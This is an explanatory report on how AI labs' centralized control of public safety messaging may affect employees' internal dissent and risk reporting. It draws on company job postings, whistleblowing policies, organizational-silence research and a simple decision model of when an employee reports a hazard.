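# How centralized safety messaging affects internal dissent and risk reporting in AI labs

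## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish a good deal about the dangers of those systems and how they handle them. This material is their safety messaging. Under centralized messaging, or message discipline, a small group decides what the company may say publicly, and the rest of the staff keep to it. The question is whether this control over public statements affects how likely employees are to raise safety concerns inside the company with people who could act on them, and in which direction. No known study measures the effect directly inside an AI lab, so most of the evidence comes from other workplaces and from individual cases.

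Suppose an AI lab releases a model and states publicly that the model reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks. Two weeks later, one of the lab's researchers tries new prompts, and the model helps in one case out of five. The test may be flawed, or the public statement may be wrong. The researcher can mention the result to a manager, take it to whoever wrote the statement, use an anonymous hotline, write to a government agency, or say nothing.

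Without the company's published statement about cyberattacks, this would be an ordinary defect. Because of the statement, anyone who raises the result is also telling colleagues that the company told the public something untrue. That could make the result harder to bring up, but it could also make it harder to ignore.

The AI Whistleblowing Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for better reporting channels at AI companies, advises insiders deciding whether to report a problem to also consider whether senior managers are likely to be unaware of it, whether the report fits their commercial aims, how the company treated people who spoke up earlier, and how independent the reporting channel is. The outcome also matters to outsiders, because they often cannot find the problem themselves. In a 2024 open letter, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies hold "substantial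 non-public information" about their systems' limits and the adequacy of their protections (Robson, 2024, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*).

### Who writes the public account

OpenAI's job posting *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems*, listed under marketing, puts one editor in charge of the company's system cards, the documents that describe how it tested a model and what safeguards it added. The editor is responsible for the narrative from the first draft to publication, and decides which details matter and which caveats to highlight. The job involves working with researchers, evaluators, red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weak points), lawyers, and marketing and communications staff. OpenAI wants the finished card to show where uncertainty remains.

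A second position, OpenAI's *Research Communications Manager, Safety*, covers research papers and the press. According to the posting, the manager turns technical safety work into stories without overstating its impact or "creating unnecessary alarm", prepares researchers for interviews, looks out for reputational risks, and keeps launches in line with the company's safety, policy and communications priorities. The researcher with the one-in-five result might therefore deal with both an editor who is supposed to show uncertainty and a communications manager who is supposed to avoid needless alarm. Neither posting specifies who decides when alarm is needed.

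Google DeepMind has a similar arrangement. According to Axios' *Communicator Spotlight* (2025), a team of 15 managed its external communications on responsibility, policy and artificial general intelligence, along with executive communications and social media. In *Senior Manager, Society, Safety & Responsibility Communications*, a posting for a contract that began in May 2026, the company wants "a unified voice on global AI policy matters" and external messages that match its internal priorities and corporate strategy. In *Communications Manager, Safeguards*, Anthropic wanted a manager to bring its safeguards, research, product, policy and legal teams together "around shared messaging". Anthropic still allows some variation. In a posting for the Anthropic Institute, its research arm on AI's effects on society, it asks for messages that stay aligned with the company's while the institute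 keeps its own voice.

Job postings describe what a company hopes a new employee will do. They are weak evidence of what happens when a researcher and a communications manager disagree, and they omit reporting lines, which can also matter. In August 2026 Google was moving a roughly 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organization, closer to lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Some inside the company feared for the team's independence and its ability to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds a worry about access. The move had not yet taken effect, so these fears are not evidence of its results. But it would link risk work to messaging more directly than a press office does, because the people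 who look for risks would share an organization with the people who present the company to governments.

Companies control what employees outside the communications team say mostly through rules. A non-disclosure agreement forbids an employee to share confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it is based on public facts. Publication review requires staff to get the company's approval before they publish research or speak publicly. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also classes unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. Contact with outside evaluators, the independent groups that test models or examine a company's safety practices, is a harder case because it requires employees to share some internal information. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*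 (2026) describes a dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI that is partly about the limits of such sharing.

### Why companies want control

Some of the reasons are quite ordinary, such as security. In their literature review for AI labs, *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out that research findings can themselves add to catastrophic risk. The prompts in the example pose a smaller version of this risk, because publishing them in full would show people how to get help with a cyberattack. OpenAI (2026) gives national security as a reason why its confidentiality agreements forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make legally protected disclosures.

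Securities law gives lawyers a role in safety messaging. A company that misleads investors about something important to its value can face lawsuits and penalties, and a careless sentence about a model's safety might count as misleading. But securities law also limits how far a company can control what its workers say. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports that in July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could have penalized workers for raising concerns with federal regulators. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such disclosures.

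Companies also want outsiders to know who speaks for them. Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper* reports that the company distanced itself from a paper arguing that AI could feasibly wipe out humanity, which Marcus Hutter, a researcher with a position at DeepMind, had co-authored. Readers could easily have mistaken his argument for the company's view. Consistent messaging can also limit exaggeration. Amanda Carl Pratt, who ran DeepMind's communications team, told Axios that hype in the industry kept her up at night and that overselling the technology helped no one.

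Safety also helps to sell products. OpenAI's job posting for a *Product Marketing Manager, Research & Safety* puts safety and preparedness in the same "strategic narrative" as the company's new capabilities. The writer in a narrative role advertised by Anthropic would use research and competitive intelligence to support the company's strategic positioning. A firm that competes partly on its reputation for care will not want an employee to contradict its claims during a launch.

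Security is the only one of these reasons that gives a company grounds to limit what colleagues tell one another, since some findings are dangerous enough to keep within a small group. The other reasons concern outsiders. If controlling what the company tells outsiders also discourages employees from speaking up internally, that is either a side effect or a sign that the company had another aim.

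### Voice, silence and dissent

Employee voice means raising a concern, objection or suggestion at work with someone who could act on it. The researcher who takes the test result to a manager is using voice, but complaining about it to a friend at lunch probably doesn't count unless the friend can act on it. Silence means withholding a concern, so an employee who noticed nothing wrong does not count as silent. Organizational silence means that many employees are withholding concerns.

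Psychological safety is a group's belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting an error, without punishment. Voice climate is the group's belief about whether speaking up is both safe and worthwhile. A team can have high psychological safety and a poor voice climate if its members feel free to speak up but don't expect it to change anything. A chilling effect occurs when fear of the consequences keeps people from saying things that the law or the company's rules permit.

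Risk reporting means passing on specific information about a hazard, an incident or a broken safety commitment, such as "The model helped in one case out of five." Internal dissent means open disagreement, within the company, with a decision or position, such as "We should withdraw the model until we fix this." People often express both at once, but a company can welcome the report and resent the dissent. A former Google employee's account in Transformer describes a fairly pure case of dissent, in which nobody had concealed a hazard. The employee opposed the terms of a planned deal with the Pentagon, wrote a 25-page counterproposal and sent it to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who passed it to senior policy staff. They never replied. Google signed the deal a few weeks later, and the employee resigned. The employee's complaint was that the company had made the wrong decision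 and had not answered the argument against it.

OpenAI's policy makes a related distinction between alleged misconduct and what it calls AI safety concerns. It investigates alleged misconduct, aims to acknowledge those reports within two business days, and ordinarily gives an update within 30 days. For AI safety concerns, compliance staff and subject experts check whether the right people are deciding with enough information. They may take the matter to senior leaders or a board committee, but OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. The review is a sensible way to handle a disagreement over judgment, but it suits the one-in-five result less well, because somebody has to establish whether that result is true.

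Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organization. Internal disclosures may go through a speak-up channel, which is a formal route such as a hotline, an ombudsperson or a board contact. Anthropic names three main channels for safety concerns, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

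External speech has to be divided by audience, because different rules apply to each. Under OpenAI's policy, employees may go to a government authority at any time without informing the company. The policy's European appendix warns that the law may protect disclosure to the media or civil society groups only in limited circumstances, for example after an authority has failed to act or when the public is in imminent danger. The policy's examples of outside authorities are all public bodies, so they don't include private evaluators. An employee who has the right to send the test result to the California attorney general may therefore have no right to send it to an independent safety researcher who would understand it better.

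Internal and external speech are also connected. Transformer's article on whistleblowing, written by a journalist who has worked with many insiders, reports that they usually raise a concern informally more than once, and that almost all then try an official channel before going to the press or legislators. This is one reporter's experience, and it covers only people who eventually talked to a reporter. Still, it is a reason not to treat a leak as proof that the employee bypassed internal channels.

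### Four rival answers

There are at least four views of what happens to internal reporting when a company tightens its control over what staff may say publicly about safety.

- **Suppression.** Employees take the rules for outside speech as a signal about unwelcome news in general, and raise fewer concerns internally.
- **Protected candor.** People speak more frankly in a meeting when they trust that their words will stay there, so control outside makes room for argument inside.
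- **Leverage.** A public promise gives employees something to hold the company to. OpenAI's own list of examples of safety concerns begins with noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its published rules for handling severe risks.
- **Common cause.** Something else, such as commercial pressure before a launch, leads managers to control messages and leads employees to keep quiet. The messaging rules themselves do little.

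These views lead to different expectations, at least when one considers a change in messaging rules by itself.

| View | Internal reporting if only control tightens | Where the effect should be clearest |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Falls | Concerns that contradict a public statement |
| Protected candor | Holds steady or rises | Sensitive concerns that staff would keep to themselves if they expected a leak |
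| Leverage | Changes only if the published promises change | Concerns about a specific promise, which staff should raise more often |
| Common cause | Stays the same | Teams under the most pressure, whatever the messaging rules |

Suppression and leverage lead to different predictions about the researcher's dilemma. If suppression is right, the researcher is more likely to report the cyberattack result when the company has made no public claim about cyberattacks. If leverage is right, a public claim makes a report more likely, especially if the claim is precise.

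Suppression and common cause are much harder to tell apart. Under either explanation, companies with strict message discipline should also have quiet employees, so simply comparing companies cannot distinguish the two. Distinguishing them would require a case where the rules on outside speech changed while deadlines, leadership and commercial pressure stayed roughly the same. Protected candor is hard to study for a different reason, which is that outsiders can observe little of frank discussion that stays private.

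More than one of these views can be true. A company's rules might let senior scientists argue freely but keep junior engineers quiet, and a published commitment might help only the employees who already feel secure enough to cite it.

### Why report counts mislead

Counting internal reports before and after a company changes its rules, or comparing the counts of two companies, could help test the four views, but the number of reports alone can mislead. Some campaigners want companies to publish such figures. Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, told Transformer that he hoped for what he calls "Level 2 transparency", in which a company releases statistics on how much its channels are used and how it resolved the reports.

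The number of reports equals the number of problems employees notice multiplied by the share they report.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems noticed | 100 | 40 |
| Share reported | 20% | 60% |
| Reports | 20 | 24 |
| Problems left unreported | 80 | 16 |

B has fewer than half as many problems as A, but its employees are three times as likely to report each one. An outsider who sees only the reports will therefore conclude that B is slightly more dangerous.

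Comparing one company with itself over time does not solve this. If B tightens its messaging rules and receives 12 reports the following year instead of 24, its employees may have become afraid and reported only 30% of the same 40 problems. Or its engineers may have done good work, leaving only 20 problems, of which employees reported 60%. The number of reports cannot show which happened.

A company's choice of what to record as a report makes the count even harder to interpret. OpenAI tells its staff that the best way to raise safety concerns is often in the normal course of research, product development and launches, and offers its compliance team and anonymous line as additional routes. A hotline in such a company mainly receives concerns that ordinary conversation has failed to resolve. Suppose that B's employees raise 24 problems, that managers deal with 20 of them in meetings, and that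 4 reach the hotline. If the managers then stop listening, 15 of the same 24 might go to the hotline. The official figure would nearly quadruple because managers had stopped listening, even though employees had raised no more problems than before.

To work out what share of the problems employees notice gets reported, researchers need to estimate how many go unreported. They can ask employees in an anonymous survey whether they have withheld a concern, though this will miss people who don't trust the promise of anonymity. They can also plant a known fault and see who mentions it. After an accident, investigators with access to documents and witnesses can work out who knew of the danger and whom they told, but this method only covers companies where something has gone wrong.

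## Theories of how outside messages affect what staff say inside

Each of the four answers depends on a theory of how people decide whether to speak. Organizational scholars have developed several such theories in detail, though none of those below is about AI labs. Most of these scholars wrote about how managers treat employees and said little about press offices, so nearly every theory needs an added step before it applies to safety messaging.

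### How silence spreads

In *Sounds of Silence*, a short version of a theory they published in 2000, Morrison and Milliken ask why a whole workforce might keep quiet about problems everybody can see. They start with top managers, who often fear negative feedback, especially from subordinates. Many managers also believe, though they rarely say so, that employees act in their own interest, that top managers know best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy company.

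Managers who think this way keep decisions to themselves, seldom survey their staff and create few channels for reporting bad news. They attribute objections to self-interest or misunderstanding, and seek feedback from people who are likely to agree with them. Employees notice this, discuss it with one another, and come to agree that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. The managers may then mistake their silence for consensus.

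When staff talk to each other about the danger of speaking up, they can come to overestimate it. Suppose someone dissents and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Some colleagues will connect the two events and tell others, and many people may soon believe that the company punishes dissent, whether or not it does. Morrison and Milliken expect such beliefs to be strongest where staff are similar to one another, stay for a long time and depend on one another's work.

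All this concerns centralized decisions, so it applies to centralized messaging only by inference, and there are two possible inferences. Managers who fear bad news and prize unity would presumably want both quiet meetings and tight control over public statements. If so, their fear causes both, and the common-cause view is right. The suppression view is right only if the messaging rules themselves change what employees believe. That is plausible, because employees judge the risk of speaking from limited and often second-hand evidence. Very few people at a lab see how a vice president receives a worrying test result, so employees may judge the risk from rules everyone can see, such as a requirement that public statements about safety be approved.

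Employees also read what their company publishes. *Timely Hypocrisy?* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2020) points out that companies describe themselves boldly partly to motivate their own staff. The researcher in the earlier example reads the statement that the model reliably refuses to help with cyberattacks as a claim about the model, but also as a hint about which test results the leadership would like to see.

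### Rules that nobody has stated

Employees can stay silent even when their manager isn't hostile. Detert and Edmondson's *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011) reports four studies, beginning with interviews at a large corporation, of people's taken-for-granted beliefs about when speaking up is risky or improper. The studies identified five such beliefs and found that they made employees reluctant to offer even suggestions that would help the company. None of the five is about public statements, but a public statement could plausibly trigger each of them, as the researcher's case illustrates.

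| Belief | What the public claim about cyberattacks could add |
|---|---|
| The boss identifies with whatever one criticizes | An executive approved the claim, so the test result looks like criticism of that executive |
| One needs solid data or a solution before speaking | One failure in five on some new prompts seems thin beside a published statement |
| One should not go around the boss | The people who can correct the claim work in communications or legal, outside the researcher's reporting line |
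| One should not embarrass the boss | A correction would be public, and so would the embarrassment |
| Speaking up harms one's career | Contradicting the company during a launch looks worse than reporting an ordinary defect |

Detert and Edmondson write, in a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, that people sometimes experience their reluctance to speak up "as a sense of inappropriateness" rather than as intense fear. A promise of no retaliation would do little to encourage a researcher who simply thinks it is inappropriate to challenge a published statement with a half-finished test.

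People can also bring these beliefs from earlier jobs, so a lab without any messaging rules would still have some quiet employees. Only silence beyond that level would count as suppression.

Colleagues can influence whether staff speak up as much as managers can. Bowen and Blackmon (2003), in *Spirals of silence*, argue that people speak up when they think their workgroup supports their position and keep quiet when they think it doesn't. They take the idea from the German public opinion scholar Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, whose "spiral of silence" explains, in their summary, how majority opinions become dominant over time while minority opinions weaken. Each person who keeps quiet makes the minority view look rarer, which discourages others who hold it from speaking up.

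In such a group, making one person slightly more cautious can silence everyone. Suppose six researchers privately doubt the claim about cyberattacks. The first will say so regardless of what the others do, the second will speak after hearing one colleague do so, the third after hearing two, and so on up to the sixth, who needs to hear five. All six end up speaking. But if a reminder about message discipline makes the first researcher wait to hear one colleague too, nobody speaks, even though the other five are as willing as before and all six still have their doubts.

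An official account of safety could start a spiral like this if it were the only view employees heard and they were fairly isolated from one another. Researchers who have lunch together, for example, would probably find out that they agree.

### The case for private discussion

The protected-candor view is based on the idea that people speak differently when they know who will hear them. A researcher who writes in an internal document that a safeguard is failing has to consider that a journalist, competitor or plaintiff's lawyer might read it, as well as colleagues. If leaks are likely, it is prudent to hedge, phone instead of writing, or say nothing. Managers who worry about leaks will invite fewer people to meetings and circulate fewer test results, and employees who never learn of a hazard can't report it. Reliable confidentiality would ease both problems.

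Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2021) argue in *Talk-action Dynamics* that organizations need places, such as brainstorms and debate forums, where people can talk fairly freely without anyone expecting immediate action. Without them, a company may fail to learn or to find new solutions. But Christensen and colleagues doubt that this arrangement is stable, because some members will eventually become impatient or disillusioned if the talk leads nowhere.

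The argument supports only keeping particular discussions confidential, which a company can do while still letting its researchers publish and give interviews. A company can also control every public sentence while its managers read the internal chat. That kind of confidentiality protects researchers from outsiders, but the people best placed to punish them are usually insiders. Managers who know that a concern will never become public also have one less reason to act on it. Theory alone cannot settle which of these effects is larger, but studies of dissent at the US central bank test whether privacy makes people franker.

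### Public promises as leverage

Public statements can also embolden employees. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen first made this argument in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), which is about corporate social responsibility (CSR), the social and environmental commitments that companies make. They use "aspirational talk" to mean a company's descriptions of itself that its current practice can't yet match. They argue that this gap between words and practice, which critics usually call hypocrisy, can lead to improvement even if the company never fully closes it.

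In later work, Christensen and colleagues explain that a public announcement creates expectations, people notice where practice falls short, and they use the company's own words to demand action. The company may find it increasingly awkward to back down. Christensen and colleagues call this process "creeping commitment", a term they take from other researchers. Employees who want their workplace to honor its promises are among those who press for action.

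Christensen and colleagues cite studies of two companies. At Shell, talk about sustainable development drew the company into dialogue with its critics and eventually led it to change some of its practices. At the pharmaceutical company Novo Nordisk, the managers responsible for corporate social responsibility (CSR) acted as "internal activists" and changed how other managers understood it. The Novo Nordisk case is closer to that of an AI lab because the pressure came from inside. However, CSR was these managers' job, and a researcher who wants to hold a lab to a statement written by its communications team may not have the same standing.

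According to Christensen and colleagues, a promise is more binding if the company makes it publicly, through someone people recognize as an authorized spokesperson. Centralized messaging should help, because nobody can dismiss an approved statement as one employee's opinion. But acting on an aspiration usually also takes precise wording, and companies often prefer vague wording because it lets them deny any particular interpretation later. A refusal rate that a model must reach before release gives a researcher a specific commitment to cite, unlike "We take cybersecurity seriously." A communications team that makes statements more official but less precise could therefore leave employees with no more leverage than before.

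Christensen and colleagues also note that if a company keeps announcing ambitious goals, its audiences may get bored or disillusioned and stop expecting the next one to matter. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020) describes a similar decline among members of the organization. When managers use rhetoric that mainly persuades themselves, members scrutinize it, and if the managers stick to it regardless, the tension leads members to disengage. The article's alternative is "agonistic" rhetoric, which leaves room for the open disagreement that strict message discipline rules out, at least in public.

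### Promises detached from practice

A more basic objection to the leverage view is that talk may replace action. The organization theorist Nils Brunsson gives the example of a company that sets up a gender equality council. The council reassures everyone that somebody is dealing with the problem, so the company can put off acting. Christensen and colleagues accept that this happens, and mention chocolate makers that declared their support for ending child slavery while cheap cocoa production in West Africa still depended on child labor. But they reject the idea that talk replaces action as a general rule, partly because it ignores what talk can do over a longer period.

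Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain how a gap between official statements and practice can last. Some organizations survive largely because outsiders regard them as legitimate, so they adopt the departments and procedures that outsiders expect. Safety departments are one of the article's examples. The organizations treat these departments as valuable whether or not they contribute measurably to the work. Close inspection would reveal that the official structure doesn't match the daily work, so the organization decouples the two. It leaves the work to professionals, keeps its goals vague and avoids collecting data on results. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals, which try to ignore information on cure rates.

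This can work without anyone making threats. Insiders and outsiders preserve confidence in the organization through what Meyer and Rowan call "avoidance, discretion, and overlooking". The researcher with the one-in-five result has produced the kind of data that people in a decoupled organization prefer not to have. A manager might thank the researcher, agree that the result is interesting, and never schedule the follow-up test. After a few such episodes, the team would have a poor voice climate even if its members felt safe.

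Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mainly where outsiders find it hard to judge what an organization produces. Customers can inspect a car, for example, but they can't as easily judge how well a school has taught its graduates. An AI model is arguably easy to judge in some ways and hard in others. Customers soon find out whether it writes working code, but they have much more trouble finding out whether its safeguards would stop a determined attacker. A lab's statements about capability could therefore follow its test results closely, while its statements about safety follow them only loosely.

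Meyer and Rowan warn that an organization that promises reform makes its present structure illegitimate, because it implies that the proper structure is still to come. Christensen and colleagues agree that promises have this effect, but see it as the reason a promise can be useful to people who want change.

### When dissent becomes resignation

Employees who disagree can also leave. *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1970) distinguishes exit (leaving) from voice (trying to put things right). Loyalty can make people stay and push for change when they might otherwise leave. Easy exit tends to weaken voice, because people who can easily leave have little reason to risk trouble by objecting. If the most valuable members leave, those who remain have a harder time getting anything changed without them.

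The threat of leaving can instead make leaders more willing to listen. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats both leaving and speaking up as burdensome, and assumes that leaders can prevent exit by changing their policy. Members with a voice in setting that policy get a share of the total gain from their staying. By this logic, a lab that would struggle to replace its safety researchers should listen to them more carefully while they might still resign. Once they have left, the lab has already suffered the loss and has less reason to concede anything.

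Hirschman's discussion of immigrants to the United States suggests that loyal people may object late but forcefully. Immigrants who had given up a great deal to come felt a strong need to like their new country, so they put off admitting any doubts. When they could no longer do so, some objected with unusual force to make the country "live up to its image". A researcher who turned down other careers to work on safety at a particular lab might similarly overlook early problems and then object strongly. If nobody answers, resignation becomes more attractive, because the researcher still cares but no longer expects to have any influence. The Google employee who wrote a 25-page counterproposal left after it went unanswered.

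### A simple model of one report

A short formula helps to show how these theories fit together. Suppose an employee reports a hazard if

p · B > q · C + k

where p is the chance that someone listens and acts, B is the benefit to the employee if they do, q is the chance of punishment, C is the cost of that punishment, and k is the effort of making the report. B includes the satisfaction of seeing the hazard fixed. The benefit to the public may be far larger than B, but it affects the decision only as far as the employee cares about it.

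Take B = 100, C = 200 and k = 5. These numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters.

| Case | p | q | p · B | q · C + k | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.1 | 30 | 25 | Speaks |
| Less chance of being heard | 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 | 25 | Stays silent |
| More chance of punishment | 0.3 | 0.15 | 30 | 35 | Stays silent |
| Less chance of punishment | 0.3 | 0.05 | 30 | 15 | Speaks, by a wider margin |
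| Safer, but less chance of being heard | 0.2 | 0.05 | 20 | 15 | Speaks |

From the starting values, the employee stops speaking up if p alone falls to 0.25 or q alone rises to 0.125. Because the harm from punishment is twice the benefit of success, one percentage point more risk of punishment cancels out two percentage points more chance of success. Rumors can have a large effect because the employee acts on their own estimate of q. If the true figure is 0.1 but the story of the missed promotion raises the estimate to 0.15, the employee stays silent even though the company has not become harsher.

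Suppression would lower p, raise q, or do both. The belief that one needs solid data raises k. If a researcher feels obliged to run another week of tests before speaking, and k rises from 5 to 11, the comparison is 30 against 31 and the researcher does not report the result. Private discussion should lower q if the employee fears a leak that managers would blame on whoever raised the concern. A precise public promise should raise p, unless the company has decoupled its promises from its work. In the last row of the table, both p and q fall, which is roughly what would happen if confidentiality protected the employee but also reduced the pressure on managers. With these numbers the employee still speaks, but would not if p fell below 0.15.

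The employee can also resign. At the starting point, speaking is worth 5 more than staying silent. If a competitor's offer is worth 10 more than staying silent, the employee will leave without speaking up. But the offer may also make dismissal less frightening. If it cuts C from 200 to 100, speaking is worth 15 more than staying silent, and the employee will speak up before considering the offer. Being able to leave easily could therefore make people quieter or bolder, depending on whether they see another job mainly as a way out or as protection if they are dismissed.

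### Ten people who see the same hazard

A company needs only one employee to report a hazard. If ten people notice the problem and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 3%. If each has a 5% chance, the chance that nobody reports it is about 60%. In this example, the company will probably hear about the problem if each person is fairly reluctant to report it, but probably won't if each is very reluctant.

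The theories in this section are mostly about influences that colleagues share. Ten colleagues hear the same rumors, work for the same managers and read the same public statements, so whatever silences one of them is likely to silence the others too. If each of the ten reported independently with a probability of 0.3, the chance that all of them would say nothing would be about 3%. Suppose instead that half of all teams have a good climate, in which each person reports with a probability of 0.55, and half have a bad one, in which the probability is 0.05. The average is still 0.3, but the chance that all ten say nothing rises to about 30%, and almost all of it comes from the teams with a bad climate.

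Assuming independence also leaves out what people expect of one another. Each of the ten may assume that somebody else has already reported the problem and that another report is hardly worth the trouble. Dependence can also encourage reporting, since if one person speaks up and comes to no harm, the other nine have a reason to lower their estimate of q. Either way, the average willingness to speak across a company is a poor guide to how often an entire team will keep quiet.

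### Observations that would separate the mechanisms

The number of reports alone can mislead, so researchers would need to look at which concerns people raise, how they phrase them, and what happens next.

An anonymous reporting line could help show whether staff stay silent out of fear or because they think speaking up would be improper. If they mainly fear punishment, they are likely to use a line they trust. If they mainly think their evidence is too thin or the matter isn't theirs to raise, anonymity should make little difference, and a manager explicitly asking for unfinished results should help more. To test for a spiral of silence, one could poll a team anonymously on whether its members believe a public safety claim, then show them the results. If many share the same doubt and reports rise with no change in rules or penalties, mistaken beliefs about colleagues' views were part of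 the problem.

The theory of protected candor is easiest to test when confidentiality changes but the rules on public speech don't, such as after a leak of internal discussions. If the theory is right, employees should then write more guarded memos and managers should hold smaller meetings, even before the company imposes new restrictions. But companies may impose them within days, after which suppression would lead to the same behavior.

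Under both leverage and decoupling, employees can initially quote the company's promises in their reports, but the company responds differently. If promises give employees leverage, a concern that cites a precise commitment should lead to a fix or a corrected statement more often than an equally serious concern that cites none. If the company has decoupled its promises from its work, the employee will get a polite reply and the company will release the model unchanged. After a few such replies, employees should stop citing the promises, and some of the most committed should resign. Records of who raised a concern, when, and when they left could show whether resignations follow reports that led to no change, and whether the remaining team members then report less.

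Testing for a common cause requires comparing safety reports with reports unrelated to the company's public claims. Suppose reports about the model's refusals fall by half in the month before a launch. If reports about expense fraud or faulty door locks also fall by half, the more likely explanation is that staff are busy or under pressure. If those unrelated reports hold steady while reports that contradict a public safety claim disappear, suppression becomes much more likely.

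## Surveys and interviews about silence at work

*An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reports on interviews with 40 full-time employees in finance, consulting, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85%) said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with a boss even though they thought it was important. About half felt comfortable speaking up in general, and roughly a quarter said they did not. The rest could speak only to certain people or about certain issues, usually their own tasks and projects rather than wider problems at the company.

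Interviewees most often avoided talking about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organization worked (35%). Fewer mentioned disagreement with company policies or decisions (22.5%) or ethical and fairness issues (20%). One man at a nonprofit said he and his colleagues generally didn't tell project directors about holes in the research process. Interviewees could give several reasons for keeping quiet.

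| Fear or belief | Share of the 40 employees |
|---|---|
| Others would see them negatively, for example as a troublemaker | 30% |
| It would damage a relationship | 27.5% |
| It would make no difference | 25% |
| They would face retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| It would upset or harm someone else | 20% |

Fear of retaliation ranks fourth among the reasons employees gave for staying silent, but Milliken and colleagues argue that being labeled a "troublemaker" can eventually do similar damage, even if no manager orders it. Colleagues trust that person less and leave them out of discussions. Without their colleagues' cooperation, they work less effectively and are less likely to be promoted. At an AI lab, a researcher who contradicts a published safety claim during a launch could plausibly earn such a label from colleagues who have to delay their work.

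The 85% is a poor estimate for workers in general. The interviewees were part-time MBA students who volunteered for a study about speaking to bosses, and people with relevant experiences may have been more likely to sign up. They were also fairly young, and a third attributed their silence partly to their own inexperience, short tenure or low rank. But MBA students probably like to think of themselves as people who speak up, so some may have underreported their silence. The interviewers didn't ask about public statements, so the study can't be used to estimate how often a company's public position kept someone quiet.

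### Different teams, same management

*Speaking Up in Groups* (Morrison, Wheeler-Smith and Kamdar, 2011) surveyed 253 engineers in 42 work groups in one division of a chemical company in India. The engineers rated how safe members of their group thought it was to speak up and how capable those members felt of doing so effectively, both on a scale from 1 to 7. The average of the two ratings measured the group's voice climate. Each group's leader separately rated how much each member spoke up.

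The 42 groups' climate scores ranged from 2.86 to 5.79, although the groups presumably all received the same signals from top management. A division-wide rule about public statements couldn't explain that gap. Such a rule could still have lowered every score, but researchers couldn't detect this by studying only one company.

Each additional point of voice climate was associated with about 0.32 more points of voice on the leaders' seven-point scale, after the researchers controlled for members' satisfaction, their identification with the group, and their view of the leader's fairness. That amounts to a difference of nearly one point between the groups with the worst and best climates. Climate mattered most for people who identified strongly with their group. An extra point of identification was associated with 1.21 more points of voice in groups with a good climate and 0.33 in groups with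 a poor one. AI labs attract many people who care deeply about safety. If the same pattern holds there, a poor climate would waste much of that motivation.

The direction of cause is uncertain because the researchers measured everything at about the same time, and a group whose members often speak up without trouble will learn that it is safe to do so. Having leaders rate the engineers avoids relying on the engineers' ratings of themselves, but leaders can rate only the speaking up they know about. The scale also mostly covers recommendations and new ideas, which are easier to offer than evidence that a safeguard has failed.

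Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations at Harvard, encountered the problem of unseen errors in eight hospital units. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, explains that she expected better-led units to have fewer drug errors. Trained investigators spent six months looking for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. They detected between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient-days, and the units whose staff thought more highly of their nurse manager's coaching had more, with a correlation of .74. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.)

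Edmondson attributed this to staff in the better-led units being more willing to report errors. Her explanation fits the correlations with coaching, which were .79 for errors known only from voluntary reports and .31, not statistically significant, for errors that investigators also found in the charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey answers, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* reports that nurse managers in the strict units he observed tended to wear business suits, and that one nurse who had made an error felt like "a two-year-old who had been bad". In the open units, nurse managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes.

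Edmondson's study covered only eight units, and only 55% of the staff returned the survey. She also acknowledged that she couldn't separate errors made from errors detected. But unlike most surveys of silence, the study had a record of errors that didn't depend entirely on staff coming forward. An AI lab could get a rough equivalent by having people outside a team rerun some of its safety tests, then checking whether the team had already reported any failures that turned up.

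### How much agreement comes from the questionnaire

When the same people rate both their team's climate and its behavior, their general mood can affect both answers. For example, someone who likes the team may rate it highly on everything. Researchers call this shared-method bias, and one of the best-known studies of psychological safety gives an idea of how large it can be.

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office-furniture manufacturer. They rated statements such as "It is safe to take a risk on this team" and how often their team looked for feedback, improved its methods and did other things she called learning behavior. The correlation between safety and learning behavior was .80. It fell to .60 when Edmondson instead used ratings of learning behavior by outside managers who received the team's work.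 Squaring these correlations gives the share of the differences in learning behavior between teams that safety could account for, which is 64% using the members' ratings and 36% using the managers'.

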